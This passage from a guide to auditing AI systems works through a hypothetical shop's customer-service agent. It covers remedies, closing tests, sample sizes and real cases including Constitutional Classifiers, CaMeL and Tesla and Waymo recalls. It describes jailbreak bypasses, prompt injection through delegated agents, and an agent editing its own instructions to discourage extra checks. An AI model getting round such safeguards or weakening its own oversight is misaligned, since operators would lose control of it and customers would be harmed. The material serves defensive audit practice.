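The auditor now has findings on all four of the shop's harms, and the shop can respond in three ways. It can retrofit the system by adding or repairing a mechanism without changing the basic design. It can redesign the system by changing the model, the architecture or the permissions to remove the hazard or add new protection against it. Or it can withdraw a function, for a few days or for good. The shop can't do everything at once, so the auditor ranks the findings first.

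### Ranking the findings

The ranking depends on how severe the harm is, how often the system is exposed to it, how much margin remains and how good the evidence is. For data disclosure, suppose 200 people a year make requests that would make an unprotected agent reveal another customer's data.

| Finding | Severity | Exposure | Margin | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Nobody can reverse it | 200 attempts a year, of which 4 succeed | 0 | 1,000 requests against both mechanisms |
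| Runaway action | Thousands of accounts, reversible if the backup copy works | Whenever the agent is running | 0 | Planted errors; nobody has tried the backup copy |
| Wrong address | One parcel each time | 100 attempts a year, of which 6 succeed | 1 | 200 requests for each combination |
| Wrong refund | One payment each time | 100 attempts a year, of which almost none succeed | 2 | The identity check blocked all 168 requests that reached it |

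With no margin left, disclosure and the runaway action come first. Disclosure ranks higher because nobody can undo it. Counting affected customers would reverse the order, since a single runaway could alter 4,000 addresses, but staff can restore an address. This is a judgement, and the auditor should state it openly instead of burying it in a score. (If auditors rate severity and exposure from 1 to 5 and multiply them, a rare catastrophe gets the same 5 points as a trivial daily nuisance.)

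Weak evidence is a reason to test again rather than to rank a finding lower. The runaway action belongs in second place only if the backup copy works, and staff could check this in an afternoon by restoring a few accounts. The margin for the address change is also uncertain, because 12 successes in 200 attempts give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3.5 to 10.2 per cent. The true rate could therefore be just above the shop's limit of 10 per cent, which would leave no margin.

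Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four criteria for weaknesses that an attacker can exploit: how far the weakness takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it requires and how easily people can find it. The first two resemble severity and the last two exposure. The criteria apply to a bypass that already works, so an auditor can't use them to rank a missing backup that nobody has needed yet.

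### Grades from financial auditing

Financial auditors already have grades for this kind of finding. They come from PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting. (The PCAOB is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees accounting firms in the United States.)

| Term | Meaning | Example from the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deficiency in design | A necessary control is missing, or could not do its job even if it worked as designed | No automatic stop |
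| Deficiency in operation | A well-designed control does not work as designed, or the person performing it lacks the authority or competence | An identity check that an update has broken |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that a material error will get past the controls | Disclosure and the runaway action |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee the company's reporting | The wrong address |
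| Compensating control | Another control that is precise enough to prevent or detect a material error | The identity check, when the prompt rule fails on a refund |

Several of the standard's rules also work well for AI systems. Severity depends on how likely an error is and how large it could be, not on whether one has occurred. The auditor also has to test a control directly and cannot infer from an absence of errors that it works, so the shop's six months without errors don't count as evidence.

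Deficiencies can add up. The shop might tolerate a prompt rule that fails 6 per cent of the time on its own, or the lack of an email telling customers about address changes on its own. Together they let a stranger change a customer's address without the customer finding out, so the auditor grades them as one finding.

A compensating control has to act fast enough for the harm in question. The shop's hourly report can't compensate for the missing stop, because the alert took 48 minutes and the limit is two.

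The standard also requires an adverse opinion if there is even one material weakness. The auditor must then conclude that the controls are not effective, however good the company's other controls are. The shop would therefore fail on the runaway action alone. If the audit's scope is restricted, the auditor instead withdraws or gives no opinion.

The analogy does not extend to backups. Under AS 2201, a control that works is not deficient just because it is the only one. If one company-wide control sufficiently addresses a risk, the auditor need not test any others for that risk. An AI auditor who copied the standard would find the shop's missing stop but would not report a missing backup where one good mechanism guards against a harm. An AI audit therefore needs a separate entry for "no backup", whatever grade the existing mechanism gets.

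Financial auditing differs from the shop's case in other ways. The PCAOB treats preventing and detecting an error as alternatives because a company can correct a wrong figure before it publishes its accounts, but the shop can't undo a disclosure. Accountants can measure most errors in money, while the shop has to decide for itself how many leaks are too many. A financial auditor's opinion applies to a particular date, which suits annual accounts better than software that changes every week.

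### What retrofits cost

| Retrofit | Advantage | Main costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter | Can judge free text | Blocks some harmless replies; uses computing on every reply |
| Permission check in code | Works whatever text the model produces | Turns away genuine customers whose details do not match |
| Human approval | Can handle unusual cases | Delay; reviewers' time and attention |
| Automatic stop | Acts within seconds | Interrupts legitimate work; someone has to restart the agent |
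| Fuller monitoring | Can reveal faults that nobody listed | Computing; alerts to read; prevents nothing unless somebody or something acts on it |

Human approval is practical only for rare actions. The shop's agent changes 260 addresses a month, and at two minutes each, a person could approve them all in under nine hours. Approving 10,000 replies at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours. A filter that flags 1 per cent of the replies would reduce this to 100 replies, or 50 minutes. But the reviewer would never read a leak that the filter missed, so they would correct its false alarms without being a backup for it. If only 2 of the 100 flagged replies were real leaks, the reviewer might also soon start approving replies out of habit.

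The threshold the shop sets for an automatic stop determines which faults it catches and how often it interrupts real work. Suppose the database refuses any address change by the agent after the fiftieth in a day and ends the agent's session. The faulty loop, which makes 50 changes a minute, would be stopped after one minute. The agent normally makes about nine changes a day, so the stop would rarely interrupt real work. A fault that altered 40 addresses a day would stay below the threshold and exceed the shop's limit of 100 on the third day, so someone still has to check the daily count.

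OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The shop's agent could alter 3,000 addresses in that hour, but the shop could still adopt the rule that staff pause the agent when they are unsure.

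### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best published figures on the downsides of a filter are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers are smaller AI systems that sort content into harmful and harmless. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may discuss.

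*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described its successor, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* summarises both.

| | First version | Latest version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protection | Successful attempts to get past the safeguards fell from 86 to 4.4 per cent | Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts |
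| Refusals | Up by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05 per cent of requests |
| Extra computing | 23.7 per cent | About 1 per cent |

At 10,000 requests a month, these rates would mean about 38 extra refusals with the first version and 5 refusals with the latest. The two protection figures cannot be compared, because one is a success rate on automated tests and the other is a count of weaknesses that people found.

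The first version's figures in the table all describe one system, but the human testing was on an earlier prototype. Sharma and colleagues offered rewards to outside testers, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. No report got answers to all ten test questions at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than the system in the table, so its success against human testers does not belong with the 0.38 figure. An auditor should therefore check that a supplier's figures for protection and cost describe the same version. (Anthropic's later summary mentions that one universal bypass, a method that works across many questions, did turn up in a bug bounty.)

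The tests also exposed an implementation error in how the output classifier was connected. After the classifier had correctly flagged harmful content, up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) still reached the user.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems under similar rules:

| System | Computing, relative to the previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Requests refused |
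| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that examines question and answer together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Latest version | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The latest version clearly uses much less compute than the previous generation. Its improvement in protection is less certain, because testing found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation and one in 198,000 attempts on the latest. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the latest version about 15 per cent of the time. The latest version also refuses slightly more requests than the two intermediate ones.

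Working in stages saves compute. A simple detector, or probe, screens all traffic by reading the guarded model's internal activity. It passes about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one small classifier also gave better protection than combining two classifiers, and used less compute.

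An auditor should still not count the two stages as backups for each other. The larger classifier examines only the exchanges that the probe flags, so it reduces wrongful refusals but can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe missed. The backup for the probe has to be something outside the filter, such as the model's own training.

### Redesigning an agent: CaMeL

Many agents read text from strangers, such as emails and web pages, and may obey instructions hidden in it. This is called prompt injection. A filter can search for such instructions, but the filter can be wrong too. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the structure of the agent instead. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it separates two models and tracks the data that passes between them:

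1. A planning model reads the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a short program for the task.
2. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy and blocks any action that breaks it.

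Separating the models stops untrusted text from adding steps to the plan. But the text could still change a value that a planned step uses, such as the recipient of an email, so CaMeL needs the labels as well.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. Later studies found larger drops in performance. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report that enabling the policy checks halves CaMeL's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They also found gaps in its data tracking, including one in ordinary code outside the part that CaMeL tracks, and they point out that nobody has proved the design sound. Their alternative has a computer-checked proof of soundness. Attacks on it succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked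 runs, and it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They left the policy checks off, so their results measure only the separation of the models. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. Nearly all the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks designed for that model might succeed. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

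The remaining attacks succeeded because CaMeL's guarantee does not carry over from one agent to the next. Each agent treats the agent that calls it as a trusted user, so untrusted material that the first agent handled safely can reach the second as an instruction. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent such material through a separate channel, no attack succeeded, but the success rate on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average. An auditor who tested each agent separately would have missed the weakness.

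The approach also has limits with agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a CaMeL-style design added checks by two different models, but both kinds of attack in the study still got past them. Broader checks caught more attacks but also blocked more legitimate work.

CaMeL would not solve the shop's main problems. It is designed for an honest user and untrusted data, but the shop's impostor is the user. It would also apply the courier's test file, because applying the file is the plan. A redesign has to address the specific hazard, which for the shop means changing the agent's permissions.

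### Open weights and filtered training data

Some developers publish a model's weights, which anyone can then download and run. The developer's filters are separate programs that run on its own servers and do not come with the download. A user could leave out a filter supplied with the weights, or retrain the model to weaken its refusals. The developer also can't repair or recall copies that people already have. An auditor should therefore count every filter, monitor and stop around the developer's own service as missing for anyone who has the weights.

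This applies only to people who hold the weights. If the shop ran its agent on a downloaded model, customers would still reach the agent only through the shop's code, so the identity check would still work.

Any protection for downloaded weights has to be in the model itself. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters out dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it, and claims in its full title that this gives open models tamper-resistant safeguards. This is plausible because removing a refusal only exposes knowledge the model already has, so anyone who wants the missing knowledge has to supply it.

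Filtering training data has an obvious weakness, because a user could supply the missing material in a prompt, through a search tool or by training the model further. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't repair a model already in use. It suits harms that depend on specialist knowledge. The shop could not use it to prevent wrong address changes, because changing addresses is the agent's job.

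### Restriction and withdrawal

A company can restrict a system by limiting who uses it, what it may do or how much it does without approval. This is often the fastest remedy, because removing a permission is usually easier than building a safety mechanism.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions diverted to a less capable model. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. At first, many people with harmless biology questions got the weaker model, but everyone else could use the new one. In August 2026 a more precise classifier reduced these diversions by about 85 per cent.

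A company that can't restrict access precisely may have to withdraw a model entirely. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

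Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. That figure is little guide to how well it blocks other techniques. Anthropic also maintains that the bypass was minor, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. But the severity of the bypass didn't affect how long American users went without access. They lost it only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. An auditor should ask whether a company can switch off one function, or access for one group of users, and should have someone demonstrate it.

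OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was more selective. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security requirements, as Axios also reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, better protection for the model's weights and additional monitoring.

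The pause applied to each workload separately, and some training and evaluation continued because it met the requirements. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. OpenAI also in effect required backup safeguards, as it designed the network controls so that no single compromise could give a model unauthorised access to the internet.

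OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this OpenAI's first pause of parts of its development over safety, and notes that the company's framework had committed it to a pause at the Critical level. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level but that its safeguards were sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber functions initially limited to a group of testers. OpenAI warned that the new monitors might interrupt legitimate work, even work apparently unrelated to cybersecurity.

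Pausing until set requirements are met is a good model for other operators because it gives every team a clear way to resume. The pause is only as strict as the requirements, though, and OpenAI both wrote them and decided when its work met them.

### A decision rule

Once the shop has decided that a finding needs a remedy, it can put four questions to each mechanism it might add:

1. Would it fail independently of the mechanisms already there?
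2. Does it cover every route to the harm?
3. Can the shop test it, both by itself and with the others switched off one at a time?
4. How much harm could occur before it is ready?

If the first three answers are yes, the shop should retrofit, which is usually faster and leaves most of the earlier test results valid. If any is no, it should look for a redesign. A mechanism that fails one of the questions may still be useful as an interim measure. For example, the shop's current filter is not independent of the agent, but it halves the leaks.

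The fourth question determines whether the function stays in use during the work. If an interim measure brings the harm within the agreed limit, the agent can keep using the function. Otherwise the shop should withdraw it until the remedy is ready. The expected number of harmful events during the work is roughly the number a year multiplied by the fraction of a year the work will take. With 6 wrong address changes a year and a three-week repair, the shop should expect about 0.35. This average is misleading for a runaway. At one a year, the chance of a runaway in three weeks would be 6 per cent, but a single runaway could alter thousands of accounts.

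The rule could push companies into too many redesigns. A new design brings new faults and makes old evidence less relevant, as AECL found when it moved software from the Therac-20 into a machine with fewer interlocks. A redesign also takes longer, and people have to live with the interim measure until it is finished. A company may reasonably accept a single mechanism against a small, reversible harm if someone authorized to make that decision signs it.

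### Applying the rule to the shop

For disclosure, the obvious retrofit is a filter running on another supplier's model. In the auditor's test, the filter and the prompt rule together let through 6 leaks in 1,000, which is below the shop's limit of 10. The prompt rule alone would let through 40, so the shop would meet its limit while the filter worked but have no backup if it failed.

The shop therefore needs to change the agent's permissions so that it can open only the logged-in customer's record. This takes about eight weeks, because the agent currently uses one login for every account. For the first two days, the agent loses access to customer records and answers only general questions. It gets access back once the new filter passes the same test on the real system. The filter stays after the redesign, because a customer's own record may include someone else's details, such as a delivery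 note that names a neighbour.

A retrofit suits the runaway action. The daily limit of 50 address changes is ordinary code in the database, so it works independently of the model. It counts the changes that reach the database under the agent's login, so it also covers loops, courier files and the queue. Refunds go through a different system, so the shop asks its payment provider to set a daily limit on them. The staff tool needs a separate limit. The auditor can test the address limit by sending the file of 4,000 false addresses again and checking that only 50 go through.

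Until the limit works, the agent is not allowed to change addresses. Staff make the changes instead, and only for customers who have logged in. There are about nine changes a day, which take staff less than 20 minutes in total.

For wrong addresses, the shop can add the identity check from the refund code, which is independent of the prompt rule. No customer requests the courier's corrections, so the check would either reject them all or need an exception. The shop sends them to a member of staff for approval instead, which takes half an hour for a file of 15. It also connects the missing email and makes the prompt rule read-only. The remaining weakness is that refunds and addresses now depend on the same check, so a single bad update could disable it for both.

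This makes the test before each update more important, and only one engineer runs it. The system needs no new mechanism for wrong refunds, but a second person has to learn the test, and both have to file the results.

| Finding | Remedy | Interim measure | Owner | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Redesign: access only to the logged-in customer's record | No access to records for two days, then a filter on another model | Director | 8 weeks |
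| Runaway action | Retrofit: daily limits that end the session | Staff change addresses; the payment provider limits refunds from today | Lead engineer | 2 weeks |
| Wrong address | Retrofit: identity check, email, staff approval of courier files | Staff change addresses | Support manager | 3 weeks |
| Wrong refund | Second person for the test; written records | No update unless both have signed the test result | Lead engineer | Before the next update |

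Whoever owns a finding needs the authority to carry out its remedy. The director owns the disclosure finding because the redesign will delay other work, and the engineer cannot order that delay.

The shop also has to decide what happens if an owner misses a deadline. The staff who change addresses by hand will keep asking when they can stop, so that repair is unlikely to be forgotten. The disclosure repair is easier to postpone, because the agent works normally with the new filter and nobody notices that the backup is still missing. The shop therefore sets the agent's access to customer records to expire after eight weeks unless the new permissions are in place.

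## Checking the fix and knowing when to audit again

In week eight, the shop's lead engineer reports that the agent can now open only the logged-in customer's record. The auditor should keep the disclosure finding open for now. The engineer may well be right, but companies usually announce a repair once they have installed it, and it may cover only some of the routes to the harm. An audit report can avoid confusion by giving each repair a status.

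| Status | What the auditor has seen |
| --- | --- |
| Reported | A statement from the company |
| Installed | The new code or setting in the version that customers use |
| Works on the original case | The test that exposed the problem, repeated without harm |
| Verified | The whole closing test, including the ablations |

For many repairs, the only evidence is the developer's statement that the problem is fixed. For example, OpenAI says it patched the flaws that outside evaluators found in its internal monitoring, but the evaluators have not checked the patches.

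### The closing test

The auditor first reproduces the original finding on the old version of the system. For the runaway action, the auditor sends the file of 4,000 false addresses to a test copy of that version again, and all 4,000 go through. If the old version had rejected the file this time, perhaps because the courier had changed its format, a good result on the new version would not show that the fix worked.

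The auditor then checks whether the new mechanism is connected and covers every route to the harm. The shop's new limit allows the agent 50 address changes a day. In the agent's first full week back on address changes, the limit's counter and the database both recorded 63 changes, so the counter missed none. The auditor also made one test change by each route: a chat, an email, a courier file, the queue, and the staff tool that edits accounts in bulk. The counter registered the first four but missed the fifth, because the staff tool uses a different login. That tool needed its own limit, which nobody had set.

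Repeating the ablations matters because one repair can undo another. By week four, the shop had two mechanisms against a faulty courier file. A member of staff had to approve the file, and the daily limit would stop the agent if the approval failed. In week eight, the redesign replaced the agent's single login with one for each customer. The limit counts changes per login, so the agent can now process a file of 4,000 addresses through 4,000 logins, making one change with each, without reaching the limit.

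| Addresses the planted file changed | Staff approval on | Staff approval off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Week 4 | 0 | 50 |
| Week 8, after the redesign | 0 | 4,000 |
| Week 9, with one limit for all the agent's logins | 0 | 50 |

With approval on, the reviewer rejected the file every time, so a test of the complete system would have missed the fault.

To test for shared failure, the auditor looks for anything that several of the new mechanisms rely on. The shop's identity checks for refunds and addresses and its new permissions all get the customer's identity from the same login service. When the auditor makes that service return the wrong customer in the test copy, all three mechanisms let a stranger through. The report needs a separate entry for this shared dependency, with an owner and a deadline.

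The repairs may also cause trouble for honest customers. The auditor submitted 400 genuine address changes, and the new check rejected 12 of them, or 3 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 1.7 to 5.2). At 260 changes a month, that would be about eight customers a month. All 12 had ordered as guests and had no account for the check to match, so the repair had in effect stopped guests from changing their addresses. In the first week of real use, most of the customers whose changes were rejected phoned the shop, and staff changed the address without checking who was calling. An impostor could also get an address changed this way, so the repair had moved part of the hazard to phone requests.

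### How many trials a claim needs

Until now, the shop has tolerated leaks on 1 per cent of the requests that would make an unprotected agent disclose another customer's data. With 200 such requests a year, that allows two leaks annually. The director wants the finished redesign to leak on fewer than 0.2 per cent of them, or at most about once every two and a half years.

Suppose the true rate is exactly 0.2 per cent, so that each request has a 99.8 per cent chance of not leaking. If the requests are unrelated, the chance that n of them produce no leak is 0.998ⁿ. The auditor wants a test that a system this bad would pass at most 5 per cent of the time:

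0.998ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.998 ≈ 1,496.4

The auditor therefore needs 1,497 requests without a leak. (Dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same answer, 1,500, and is easier to remember.)

A test that tolerates one leak has to be longer. The auditor adds the chance of exactly one leak, which could happen on any of the n requests:

0.998ⁿ + n × 0.002 × 0.998ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 2,371. The extra requests give a good system a better chance of passing.

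| Leaks allowed | Requests needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.02% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,497 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 2,371 | 92% | 31% |

A system at half the permitted rate will fail either test most of the time. After a failed test, the auditor therefore can't yet support the claim that the system is below the limit, but the failure doesn't prove that the system is over it.

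The auditor has to choose the test before starting. If the auditor plans 1,497 requests, sees one leak, and only then extends the test to 2,371, a system with a true leak rate of exactly 0.2 per cent would pass 7.6 per cent of the time, because it gets two chances to pass. If the shop repairs the cause of the leak, the count starts again from zero. The auditor should then write new requests, since the engineers have seen the old ones.

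All these figures assume the trials are unrelated. Suppose 1,500 requests consist of 150 tricks in ten wordings each. A system that resists a trick in one wording will probably resist it in the next, so the later wordings add little evidence. If the results for the same trick have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for correlated votes makes the test worth roughly 1,500 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 273 unrelated requests. Finding no leaks in 273 requests rules out only rates above about 1.1 per cent, which is not enough even for the shop's old limit.

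An auditor cannot measure this correlation from a test without leaks, because every result is the same. The auditor can estimate it from an earlier test that did produce leaks or, more cautiously, count the tricks instead of the wordings. Sending one request 1,500 times is even worse, because it only measures how consistently the system handles that request.

The shop's auditor chooses the longer test, varies the requests as much as possible and keeps only those that make the unprotected agent leak.

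| Switched off | Leaks in 2,371 requests |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 |
| Prompt rule and filter | 9 |
| New permissions | 14 |

The system passes. Its one leak was a delivery note that named a neighbour, in a record the customer was entitled to open. Without the new permissions, the leak rate rises to 0.6 per cent, which is above the new limit of 0.2 per cent but below the old limit of 1 per cent. The margin under the new limit is therefore one, because losing one mechanism is enough to exceed it. Under the old limit the margin is two, because the system exceeds it after losing two mechanisms, when the prompt rule alone lets 4 per cent through. The auditor reports both margins.

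### The recall of Tesla's Autopilot

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had to check a software repair to more than two million Tesla cars. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The driver is the backup for the software, so the car checks that the driver is paying attention.

NHTSA spent almost two years investigating whether those checks were strong enough. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that NHTSA analysed 956 crashes and set 489 aside because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 included at least 13 fatal crashes. In 109 crashes, NHTSA could measure how long before the impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. The driver would have had at least five seconds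 in 59 of them, and more than ten seconds in 19 of those 59. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had weak checks on the driver and controlled the car to a degree that invited too much confidence.

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V-838 for all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the five parts of the remedy:

- Drivers can choose to turn Autopilot on with one pull of the lever. If they then override the steering by accident, the whole system switches off and the car slows noticeably, so they realise that they have to drive.
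- The attention checks become stricter near traffic controls off the highway.
- The car monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot starts.
- Drivers lose Autopilot for a week after it has shut off three or five times for inattention, depending on whether the cabin camera is available.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the warning text is larger and higher on the screen.

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 because Tesla had recalled the cars. The same day, it opened a query, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. Its reasons, given in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), included crashes after the update and preliminary tests of updated cars.

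NHTSA had found 20 crashes in cars with the update installed, and they covered all three types from the original investigation.

| Type of crash | Original investigation | With the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The front of the car hit something that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| The driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

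The proportions are almost identical. A remedy that worked on only one type of crash would probably have changed the mix, though 20 crashes are too few to be sure. But a remedy that did nothing and one that halved every type would both leave the mix unchanged. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the update, which it needed to tell these apart.

The tests are more informative about how the remedy works. When testers obscured the camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the update. This is close to an ablation, because it removes one source of information about the driver and checks what the rest of the system does. NHTSA also found that the single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers had to find it in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. In a closing test, the auditor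 would record this part of the remedy as installed but not connected for every driver who had left it off.

Tesla also changed the remedy later by adjusting the sensitivity of the checks that follow activation, so a test of the December version would not have described the cars on the road in May. Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce two kinds of crash, one of them involving loss of grip on wet roads, and NHTSA wanted to know why these were not part of the recall. If crashes fall after several such updates, it is hard for an evaluator to say which change was responsible.

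Some researchers doubt that attention checks can work at all. Missy Cummings, who studies how people work with automated systems, told Fortune (2024) that drivers can keep their eyes on the road while thinking about something else, and that no monitoring technology can force them to pay attention. If she is right, counting warnings or eye movements will overstate how good the backup is. This is a strong reason to judge the remedy by crashes per mile, or by how fast drivers take over in a test, though better checks could still help with drivers who look away.

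By 28 January 2026, Tesla had reported 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent, as remedied, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This high completion rate shows only that nearly all the cars received the update.

The query's current status is unclear. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, an unofficial and undated list, shows it as open, but the newest entry there is from November 2024. In late April 2026, a USA TODAY article in Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends* (2026) listed five open federal investigations into Tesla, and this query was not among them. Neither these lists nor NHTSA's opening documents contain a verdict on the remedy.

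A regulator may close an investigation without verifying the repair. In April 2026, NHTSA ended its investigation of a Tesla feature that moves a car across a car park by remote control. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* explains that the incidents were rare, mostly caused minor damage at low speed and injured nobody, and that Tesla had updated the software. NHTSA added that closing the case did not rule out a defect. An auditor can sensibly accept weaker evidence when the harm is minor, but should then record the repair as accepted, not as verified.

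### Waymo's school buses and freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over if a software repair fails. In 2025, school officials in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December. It had already finished installing the repair across its fleet in November, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

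In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into the repair, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

This reply has the same weakness as the shop's six clean months. A citation requires somebody to notice and report the violation, and school buses run much less in summer. A count of the stopped buses Waymo's cars had met since the latest change would be far better evidence. If they had met 1,497 in varied conditions and passed none illegally, Waymo could claim a violation rate below 0.2 per cent.

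Waymo has also recalled cars twice in six months for driving where a freeway was closed. In June 2026, it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after more than a dozen had entered freeway construction zones since early April. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved the software. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones. Waymo stopped all its freeway driving in the US and filed another recall, for cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep going. It was still working on a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

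The two recalls are similar enough to suggest that the June repair did not address every way the hazard can arise. Halting freeway driving until a remedy is ready was the right interim measure. Before the second recall is resolved, an auditor should test closures that differ from those in the incident reports, such as a lane that closes while the car is already in it, because engineers tend to repair the cases they have seen.

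### What ends an audit's validity

A repair remains verified only while the system stays the same, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. To know when a finding has lapsed, the auditor needs a written record of what it depends on. In the shop's report, the disclosure finding lists the version of the agent's code, the model, the prompt, the three tools, the filter's supplier and the kinds of customer in the test. The finding lapses when any of these changes, or after twelve months if none do.

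| Change | How it could undo a finding in the shop | What to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model | It relies on a safeguard that the old model did not need | Every ablation and the joint-failure test |
| New tool | Gift vouchers pay out money without passing through the refund code | The list of routes; the refund tests |
| New permission | The agent's login can now edit the filter's rules | The list of what each login can change |
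| New prompt | A Christmas prompt asks the agent to be generous with refunds | Strangers' requests, with the identity check off |
| New supplier | The filter's new supplier runs it on the agent's model | The joint-failure test |
| New user group | Business customers share one account among many staff, so matching the account no longer identifies a person | The identity check, with the new users |
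| Incident | A real attacker finds a trick that the auditor never tried | The incident itself, then the closing test |
| The system edits its own instructions | The agent adds a note that discourages extra checks | Single removals, on the full text |

The last row is the easiest to miss because nobody at the shop has changed anything. Read-only safety rules don't stop the agent from writing such notes. The shop should therefore save a copy of everything the agent reads as instructions, including its own notes, and treat any difference from that copy as a change of prompt.

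Repeating the whole audit after every edit would be too expensive, and staff would soon stop reporting edits. A new model needs the full set of tests, but a small change, such as a new greeting, can trigger a short test that sends 59 requests with each safeguard removed on its own. If none of those requests causes harm, that is enough to rule out harm rates above 5 per cent. The short test is much weaker than the closing test, but it would expose a safeguard that has stopped working altogether.

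Some changes happen without notice, such as when a supplier updates a model but keeps its name. The shop can require notice of changes in its contract, but it also needs its own way to detect them.

### Annual, event-triggered and continuous audits

Suppose again that an update breaks the shop's identity check in March.

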